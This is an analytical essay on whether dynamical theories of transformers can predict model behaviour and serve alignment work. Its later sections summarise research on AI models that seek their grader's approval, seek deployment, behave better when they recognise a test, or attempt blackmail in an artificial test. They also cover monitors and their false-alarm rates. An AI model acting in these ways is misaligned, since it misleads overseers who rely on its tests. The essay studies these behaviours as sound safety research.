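Nearly all the clustering theorems assume that every layer applies the same map, an assumption that Geshkovski and colleagues made for "mathematical convenience". When the layers apply different maps, a path need not approach any map's fixed point. For example, the rule "halve it and add one" has the fixed point 2, and "halve it and subtract one" has the fixed point −2, but a path that follows the two rules in turn ends up alternating between 2/3 and −2/3.

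In the clustering theory, groups of token vectors merge until one is left, but in Pythia-12B they formed and broke up twice. Johnson and Huo followed 65 token vectors through the model's 36 layers, five from a question about the Earth's shape and 60 from example phrases. They linked any two vectors with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9. The largest linked group contained 12 vectors at the input, 63 after one layer, and 31 at layer 8. It contained all 65 from layer 17 to layer 28, but only 15 by layer 35. Weights that differ between layers are an obvious explanation, although the MLPs may also contribute.

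Many of the theorems also describe the state after infinitely many layers. ALBERT-base collapsed only when it was run well past its normal depth, so the theorem about the end state did not predict how the model ordinarily behaves.

Other infinite limits cause similar problems. *A Mean-Field Theory of Transformers* (2026) proves how quickly a transformer, trained or not, approaches its limiting behaviour as the numbers of tokens and attention heads grow. But there is still no theory of the random deviations that remain when both numbers are finite. Such a theory would help estimate how far a real model is likely to be from the limit.

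### The missing MLP

Theorists disagree about how much it matters that most of these models leave out the MLP. Rigollet expects that MLPs and multiple heads can be added later "without altering the core behavior". Bruno and colleagues warn that some MLPs could change the behaviour qualitatively.

Huo and Johnson's measurements on GPT-2 support the warning. Attention no longer became concentrated in deeper layers when they removed the MLPs but kept normalization, but it did when they removed both. The model with only attention therefore concentrates attention as the full model does, but apparently for a different reason. Without normalization, the vectors grow longer from layer to layer, which sharpens attention. GPT-2 normalizes the vectors that enter each layer, so Huo and Johnson attribute its concentrated attention to the learned matrices and the MLPs.

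Normalization also changes what the tipping theory predicts. Without it, extra layers soon stop delaying the bad output. If each layer scales the vectors back down, attention stays spread out and the prompt keeps its influence, so each extra layer delays the bad output further, without limit. Applying the theory to a deep model would therefore require knowing which case the model resembles.

Some mathematicians are now adding MLPs to the theory. *Stochastic Scaling Limits and Synchronization by Noise in Deep Transformer Models* (2026) covers networks with both attention and MLPs, and separates how much each contributes to the rate at which differences die out, but its results are for networks at initialization, before training. *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM* (2025) questions how much simplified theories can reveal about trained MLPs. It instead starts from a hypothesis about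 what trained MLPs compute and tests it in real models.

### From vectors to text

A theory can be right about the vectors and still give the wrong impression of what the model will write. Between layers 17 and 28 of Pythia-12B, all 65 vectors belonged to one linked group, which looks like a loss of distinctions. Over the same layers, the distance between the average "round" vector and the average "flat" vector rose from 59% to 81% of its eventual maximum. The model was getting better at separating the two answers while its tokens appeared to have merged. (Linking can also exaggerate a merger, because two vectors at opposite ends of a chain of links may be far apart.)

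Extending a result from one forward pass to a whole generated text is harder still. In *Compression, Dynamics, and Control in Large Language Models*, Kelly argues that generation has attractors, partly on the grounds that attention is mathematically equivalent to one step of a modern Hopfield network, a model of memory that moves from a partial pattern toward the nearest stored one. But Kelly acknowledges that this equivalence holds within a single forward pass and does not establish that attractors exist across generated tokens.

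Kelly also accepts that current evidence cannot distinguish attractors from other explanations of why models persist in a behaviour, and proposes comparing how hard it is to push a model out of a behaviour with how hard it is to push it in. This would be useful, but a difference between the two would not be enough to show an attractor. One direction may be easier simply because it has more possible outcomes, just as leaving the right answer may be easier in Akarlar's swaps between true and false answers because there are more wrong ones. The experiment would need controls with the same number of alternatives on each side.

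### Failures without examples

To use the tipping formula, someone has to supply examples of good and bad output. For a medical assistant, Johnson and Huo suggest taking the good examples from clinical guidelines and the bad ones from documented misdiagnoses. For a legal assistant, the bad examples would come from records of lawyers whom courts or regulators have sanctioned.

These sources contain only mistakes that someone has already noticed. Suppose a medical assistant starts to confuse two new drugs with similar names. No bad example describes this error, and the answer may be worded much like a guideline, so the answer's vector could easily be closer to the good examples. The formula would then classify the error as good output. More examples help with known kinds of failure, but there is no general way to collect examples of a kind nobody has thought of.

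Cherukuri and Varshney's account of common misconceptions has the same difficulty. They propose that a task with K misconceptions has K basins, and they find the basins by running K-means, a clustering algorithm, on the vectors of false answers. But K-means divides almost any set of points into as many regions as the user requests, so the regions are not evidence of basins. A new misconception would be assigned to the nearest existing region.

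### What a fair test needs

Johnson and Huo tested the tipping formula on six small models and compared it with a simple baseline that always predicts immediate bad output. The formula was right in 16 of 18 cases (89%), and the baseline was right in 13 (72%).

The formula got three more of the 18 cases right than the baseline did, too small a difference to be convincing with so few cases. A forecaster with a true success rate of 72% would get 16 or more right about 8% of the time. The formula and the baseline also faced the same cases, so only those where they differ help determine which is better. Even if the formula won three such cases and lost none, coin tosses would produce that result one time in eight.

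How many cases would be enough? Suppose a theory's true hit rate is p₁ = 0.90 and the baseline's known rate is p₀ = 0.72. By convention, a test should have at most a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none, and at least an 80% chance of finding a real one (its power). The usual approximation for the number of independent cases is

n = [(1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

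The numerator is about 0.88 + 0.25 = 1.13. Dividing by 0.18 gives 6.3, and squaring gives about 40. With 40 cases, the theory would have to get at least 35 right. A forecaster with 72% accuracy would do that less than 2% of the time, and a theory with 90% accuracy would do it about 79% of the time.

With 21 independent cases, the theory would need to get 20 right, and a theory that is right 90% of the time would do that only 36% of the time. In its larger test, the tipping formula got 19 of 21 cases right, one too few, and the cases were not independent because they came from only three prompts.

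Let ρ be the correlation between the results of two models on the same prompt. N cases, with m models per prompt, are then worth about

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent cases. The table applies this to seven models. Nobody has measured ρ for this test, so the values are only illustrations.

| Correlation ρ | Value of 3 prompts on 7 models | Prompts needed to equal 40 independent cases |
|---|---|---|
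| 0 | 21 cases | 6 |
| 0.2 | 9.5 cases | 13 |
| 0.5 | 5.3 cases | 23 |
| 1 | 3 cases | 40 |

Adding more models helps little. If ρ is 0.5, each prompt counts as at most two independent cases however many models answer it, so three prompts count as at most six. Models from the same family would add even less. A better test would use several dozen unrelated prompts and include enough of each outcome that always predicting the same one would score badly.

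The test should also define failure the same way the theory does. In the audit of the six small models, Claude classified 704 generated sentences, and human labels matched all of its decisions. However, the "bad" category included off-topic and degenerate sentences as well as false and harmful ones, whereas the bad examples for the flat-Earth question were statements that the Earth is flat. If a small model rambled about something else, the audit would count this as bad output, even though it is not the switch from "round" to "flat" that the theory describes.

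Finally, the test has to be one the theory could fail. Johnson and Huo (2025), in *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior*, calculated a tipping point of 10 and got the same number by simulating the attention head. But they derived the formula from that head, so the agreement confirms the algebra and provides no evidence about full language models.

### What simple theories are for

Many theorists would reply that they never aimed to forecast individual outputs. Rigollet calls his models "deliberately simplified" and says he wants to isolate the mathematical structure behind the tokens' collective behaviour, not reproduce every part of a transformer. Johnson and Huo, who do want to forecast, argue that adding every missing detail to their formula would amount to rebuilding the AI.

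Raju and Netrapalli compare their two-number error formula with the physics of fluids. Engineers can often use a fluid's density and viscosity to predict how it will flow, without tracking its molecules. Raju and Netrapalli acknowledge that the comparison is limited, because physicists have a well-developed mathematical account of how a few numbers can replace many details, and nobody has one for language models. They don't expect two numbers to predict accuracy perfectly, and they leave open whether the approach extends beyond simple repetitive tasks.

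Simple models are worth studying because a theory that isolates one mechanism can show that the mechanism is sufficient for an effect, and an experimenter can then look for it in a real network. The LessWrong tests measured the interaction energy for this reason. Their finding that it falls in trained models was informative because the theory had made a definite prediction.

A simple theory can also guide design. Rigollet's result on normalization matches engineers' experience that a model makes better use of depth when it normalizes only the vectors entering each layer. The theory of long prompts supports the practice of sharpening attention as the context grows.

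Guiding design is easier than predicting a particular failure because a design choice applies to every prompt. An engineer comparing two kinds of normalization needs to know which one usually preserves more differences between tokens, and the theory can be wrong about many individual prompts without changing the answer. To predict a particular failure, the theory would have to be right about that specific prompt, even when two continuations are almost equally likely and a small effect the theory omits could decide between them.

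## Uses for alignment work

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems behave as developers and users intend. They would most like a theory of behaviour to predict, before release, which inputs, conversation lengths or changes in training will make a system misbehave. No dynamical theory does this yet. A theory could still suggest design rules, provide warnings during use, forecast the effects of training, or support an argument that a system is safe, but these uses require very different degrees of accuracy.

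### Design rules

Attention scaling, which sharpens attention as the context grows, is a good template for design rules. It addresses a problem that comes from the arithmetic of attention, and engineers can test it with little effort by running a model with and without it.

Harmful advice and dishonesty depend mostly on what a model has learned. Two networks with the same architecture can respond in opposite ways to a request for help with a poison, so adjusting the attention mechanism is unlikely to prevent these failures.

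Johnson and Huo propose two ways for developers to use the tipping formula. They could train a model until the inner products in the formula favour good output, or add content to the conversation that moves the tipping point beyond the longest output the model can produce. The second idea amounts to choosing a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) by formula. A fair test would compare that prompt with one written in the ordinary way.

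### Warning signals during use

Johnson and Huo also propose using their formula as a monitor that recalculates the tipping point at each turn of a conversation. They intend it for models that run on phones without an internet connection, where no outside filter can check the output. The monitor would give some indication of its own reliability, since a value of C·(D − B) near zero means the conversation is close to the boundary. But it needs examples of good and bad output for every subject.

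*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) starts from a model's normal behaviour instead. Developers train chat models to act as a helpful assistant, which is their default persona. Lu and colleagues told three models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) to play 275 other roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost. For each role, a model answered 240 questions under each of five different instructions. The researchers averaged the residual-stream vectors of the responses that fully adopted a role, and subtracted this average from the one for the model's ordinary answers. They call the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. A response scores high on it when the model is acting as its default persona.

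Other AI models then played the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations in each of four domains. The tested models stayed near their default persona when they helped with coding or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI. This happened in all three models, whichever AI played the user.

Lu and colleagues tested whether drift leads to harm by giving a model a role and a harmless question, followed by a harmful request. The model's position on the axis after the first answer correlated with the rate of harmful second answers at 0.39 to 0.52, so it accounted for about 15% to 27% of the variation. Models near the assistant end rarely gave harmful answers. Farther away, the rate also depended on the role. Models playing a demon gave harmful answers more often than models playing an angel, though the two roles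 are about equally far from the assistant.

The user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's next position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved. Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends more on the latest message than on the model's earlier position. That would count against basin theories, in which the earlier state should matter a great deal. However, their regression didn't include the earlier position as a predictor, and users write each message in response to the conversation so far. A more direct test would be to predict the new position from both the message and the earlier position.

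A small program that reads only the user's message can predict more than half of the variation in the axis reading, so it could serve as a baseline for any internal monitor.

### The false-alarm problem

Johnson and Huo's formula was right in about 90% of test cases, but that may not be accurate enough for a warning system. They tested it on questions chosen to provoke bad output, which is much rarer in ordinary use.

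Suppose a monitor catches 90% of bad turns (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 90% of good turns (its specificity), and that one turn in a thousand is bad. A million turns then include 1,000 bad ones, of which the monitor catches 900. It also raises 99,900 false alarms on the 999,000 good turns. Only 900 of its 100,800 alarms are right, or about one in 112. Improving the specificity makes a large difference:

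| Specificity | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 900 | 99,900 | 1 in 112 |
| 99% | 900 | 9,990 | 1 in 12 |
| 99.9% | 900 | 999 | About 1 in 2 |

Improving sensitivity barely helps. Even if a monitor with 90% specificity caught every bad turn, only one in 101 of its alarms would be correct. If false alarms were independent, a harmless 30-turn conversation would also have about a 96% chance of triggering at least one. AUROC doesn't reflect this problem because it doesn't depend on how common failures are.

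How much false alarms matter depends on what happens next. Nobody could review 100,000 alarms in every million turns by hand, but an automatic correction that rarely does damage could be worthwhile. Lu and colleagues tested one, called activation capping. It changes a vector h only if its projection onto the axis v is below a threshold τ:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

If v has length one and τ is 5, capping adds 3v to a projection of 2 to bring it up to 5, and leaves a projection of 7 unchanged. Lu and colleagues applied capping in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. On 1,100 prompts that assigned the model a persona likely to comply with a harmful request, capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60%. It did not lower overall performance on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

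The threshold Lu and colleagues chose was close to the average projection for ordinary assistant answers, so capping must also alter many harmless answers. The threshold would therefore be nearly useless as an alarm, although capping seems to do little harm as a correction. Capping is far from a complete defence, since an attack that worked 80% of the time would still work about 32% of the time after a 60% reduction in its success rate. Lu and colleagues also selected the layers and threshold by comparing many combinations, so the benefit could be smaller on new attacks.

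### Forecasts of what training will do

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Developers want to know in advance whether a training run will also make the model more deceptive or more likely to tailor its answers to please its grader.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and co-authors at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, proposes a mathematical framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It describes a model by how common a trait is in its behaviour, and quantifies the training pressures that make the trait more or less common. The aim is to identify the pressures behind misaligned traits, so that developers can change those pressures instead of correcting the behaviour afterwards.

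The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, training on a wider variety of tasks favours strategies that work across many kinds of task. Seeking reward is one such strategy, because a model can work out what its grader rewards whatever the task.

A small calculation shows how variety can have this effect. Suppose training is divided equally among K environments. Each has a local strategy that works only there, while one general strategy works everywhere, and both earn full reward. The model keeps one adjustable score for the general strategy and a separate score for each local one, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Ordinary gradient training raises the score of a successful strategy in proportion to how often the model uses it. The general strategy gets practice in every environment, but each local strategy gets practice in only 1/K of the training. If p_G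 and p_L are the probabilities that the model uses the general and the local strategy, then

d/dt log(p_G / p_L) = c (p_G − p_L / K)

where c is positive and shrinks as the model approaches full reward. The general strategy gains on the local ones whenever p_G is larger than p_L/K, and once it starts gaining it continues to do so. If a model initially uses the local strategy 10% of the time and the general one 0.1% of the time, the general strategy gains only with more than 100 environments. If it is ten times rarer at the start, the threshold rises to 1,000 environments, so the boundary is a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes. The toy model in *Physics of RL*, an earlier post on reward-seeking, has a nearly straight boundary of the same kind.

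The calculation also shows why such forecasts are hard. The outcome depends on how often the model uses each strategy before training, and the important strategies may be very rare. To see ten examples of a strategy that appears once in 100,000 responses, a researcher would need to sample about a million responses. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* likewise emphasizes the starting point and describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which strategies that are already common gain the most.

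Van der Weij and his co-authors verified their framework empirically across RL pipelines and models. The framework is closer to what alignment researchers need than the clustering theorems are, because it tracks behavior directly. For a developer, the decisive test would be whether it can use measurements from the start of a new run to predict a trait's frequency at the end more accurately than a straight-line extension of the early trend.

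RL seems surprisingly predictable in one respect. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a single dominant component of the weight changes accounts for more than 99% of the improvement in reasoning, and that this component changes almost linearly during training. In tests with eight models and seven training algorithms, researchers used this pattern to estimate the final weights from early checkpoints, which made training up to 2.5 times as fast while keeping more than 96% of the reasoning performance. But an accurate forecast of average reasoning scores can still miss a rare unwanted behavior, which might depend on the small part of the weight change that the method leaves out.

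Some calculations are exact but narrow. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) reduces several training methods to an equation for Δ, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of a preferred and a rejected answer. One of these methods is direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of such answers. If gradient descent acts directly on Δ, this method gives

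dΔ/dt = b / (1 + exp(b(Δ − Δ₀)))

where Δ₀ is the value for a reference model and b is a setting of the method. With b = 1 and a start at Δ₀, the margin grows by 2 after 8.4 units of time, by 4 after 58 and by 6 after 408. The preference therefore keeps getting stronger, but ever more slowly. This equation covers two answers to one prompt, whereas alignment researchers mostly worry about side effects on other prompts.

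A contest in late 2026 showed how hard the side effects of training are to predict. *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover. (imperfectly but significantly better than chance)* (megasilverfist, 2026) describes an experiment in which a research group trained models to show more or less of each of 24 tendencies and measured how the others changed. Before publishing the data, the group invited outsiders to submit predictions or theories. The best entries had an average rank correlation of 0.30 to 0.36 with the results, depending on how the scoring treated blank predictions. A score of 0 meant no information, and the highest possible score was 0.85. Under the intended scoring, the leading entry was a theory based on human psychology. A dynamical theory of training could be tested in a similar contest, with these scores as the baseline to beat.

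Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* that removing the training examples that show a bad trait often fails to remove the trait from versions of Google's Gemini. One of the traits was a tendency to attempt blackmail in an artificial test. Having a different model write the answers to a small set of training prompts removed this tendency, but deleting the same prompts did not. They still don't know which features of the data transmit such behaviour.

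Theories of token vectors have no variable for a model's traits. Betley (2026) argues in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* that alignment research needs concepts that match training dynamics. He proposes the cognitive pattern, a computation inside a model that influences its actions and can gain or lose influence during training. If researchers could identify and measure these patterns, a dynamical theory might be better off using them as its state than token vectors.

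### Safety arguments from stability

Dynamical systems theory might also let a developer argue that a model is safe without testing every prompt, if good behaviour were an attractor and no conversation could leave its basin. Johnson and Huo suggest that alignment training could in principle create such an attractor by making B·D smaller than B·B, but warn that a new subject or a hostile prompt could reverse the inequality.

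In the one-head model, a user can overcome the attractor even if the inequality holds. Take B = (1, 0), D = (0.5, 0.9) and T = 1. B·D is 0.5 and B·B is 1, so without new input the head would produce B forever. Suppose the user adds Ds after ten Bs. The last item is then D, so D becomes the query and receives more attention. Six Ds are enough to make the next output D. The stability proof assumes that the head only continues its own text, so it doesn't apply to a conversation, where the user adds text too.

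A safety argument would have to include the user. Engineers do this with an invariant set, a set of states that the system can never leave under any allowed input. For example, let

xₜ₊₁ = 0.8xₜ + uₜ

where x measures how far a system has drifted and u is the input. If u is always between −1 and 1 and x starts between −5 and 5, x stays in that range forever, because 0.8 × 5 + 1 = 5. But if inputs can reach 1.5, x can approach 7.5. The guarantee is only as good as the limit on the inputs, and nobody has a useful limit on how far a message can push a language model.

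To apply this argument to a real model, researchers would need a set of internal states that reliably corresponds to good text. They would also have to prove that no permitted message, document or tool result can move the trained network out of that set. Under ordinary random sampling, every token has some probability, so they could only prove that leaving the set is unlikely. Even a failure probability of one in a million per turn would mean about 1,000 failures in a billion turns.

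None of the existing theorems comes close to this. The theorems about clustering and the Jacobian don't distinguish good text from bad, so a model could meet their conditions and still be stably harmful. The tipping formula does, but only in a much simplified attention head.

The available measurements don't suggest that the default persona is a strong attractor either. Lu and colleagues conclude that training after the initial phase leaves models only "loosely" tied to it. Further training could also change the dynamics. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that a persona formed during instruction-tuning, the stage that teaches a model to act as an assistant, may not stay stable under later reinforcement learning.

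Experiments provide more encouraging evidence. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) used RL on realistic scenarios to strengthen beneficial traits. Behaviour improved on dozens of benchmarks, including in domains outside the training, and the improvement persisted under adversarial pressure. We would expect this if good behaviour were fairly stable. But such tests cover only the attacks researchers tried, so they can support a safety argument but not prove safety.

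### Hidden aims and models that notice tests

Some failures have no recognizable bad state. A model that optimizes only for its grader's approval will write the same answers as an honest model as long as the grader rewards honest answers. Its vectors may differ, but researchers can't use examples of bad output to find the difference, because the model hasn't produced any yet.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, created a situation in which the two aims lead to different choices. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of an RL run that included no safety training. They trained each version on invented documents that described the grader as wanting one thing and users or developers as wanting another, then checked whose wishes it followed. Later versions followed the grader's wishes more. vigji (2026), in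 *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect. The two training runs differ in many ways, so this doesn't refute the original finding, but RL evidently doesn't always have this effect.

Reward is only one of the aims that training might instil. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes a model that seeks a high reward on the current task from one that seeks to have each of its actions reinforced, and from one that seeks to be deployed. All three might behave well in the same test but act differently when, for example, bad behaviour would make deployment more likely. A direction in vector space that separates good text from bad may not separate these aims.

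Tests can also understate a model's failure rate if the model behaves better when it recognizes a test. Suppose a model would misbehave in 1% of cases, but behaves well whenever it recognizes a test, which it does 99% of the time. A thousand tests would then produce an average of 0.1 failures, and developers would see none about 90% of the time. A thousand real cases would produce about ten. A dynamical theory fitted to the test results would have the same error, because the data would contain almost nothing from the conditions in which the model fails.

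### Theory, evaluations and interpretability

The main argument for investing in theory is that tests cover only a small sample of possible inputs. If one prompt in a million causes a serious failure, a test of 10,000 random prompts has a 99% chance of missing it. A theory could in principle identify such prompts, or reveal a problem with a training plan before a developer pays for the run. Theory is also cheap compared with training large models, and it has already helped engineers avoid networks that can't learn.

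But evaluations and interpretability (the study of what happens inside trained models) give developers information about the model they intend to release. An evaluation can show that this model gives dangerous medical advice, even if nobody understands why. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems and measuring progress by experiment. Dynamical theories should meet the same standard, especially those whose supporters promise warnings about real chatbots.

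On present evidence, a developer with a limited safety budget should spend most of it on evaluations and interpretability. The next priority should be theories of how traits spread during training, because they address decisions that developers make before each run and new runs can prove them wrong. More theorems about token clustering are unlikely to make a particular model safer soon, though they may be good mathematics. A basin monitor would be worth funding if it caught more failures than either a simple probe or a program that reads only the text, at the same false-alarm rate.
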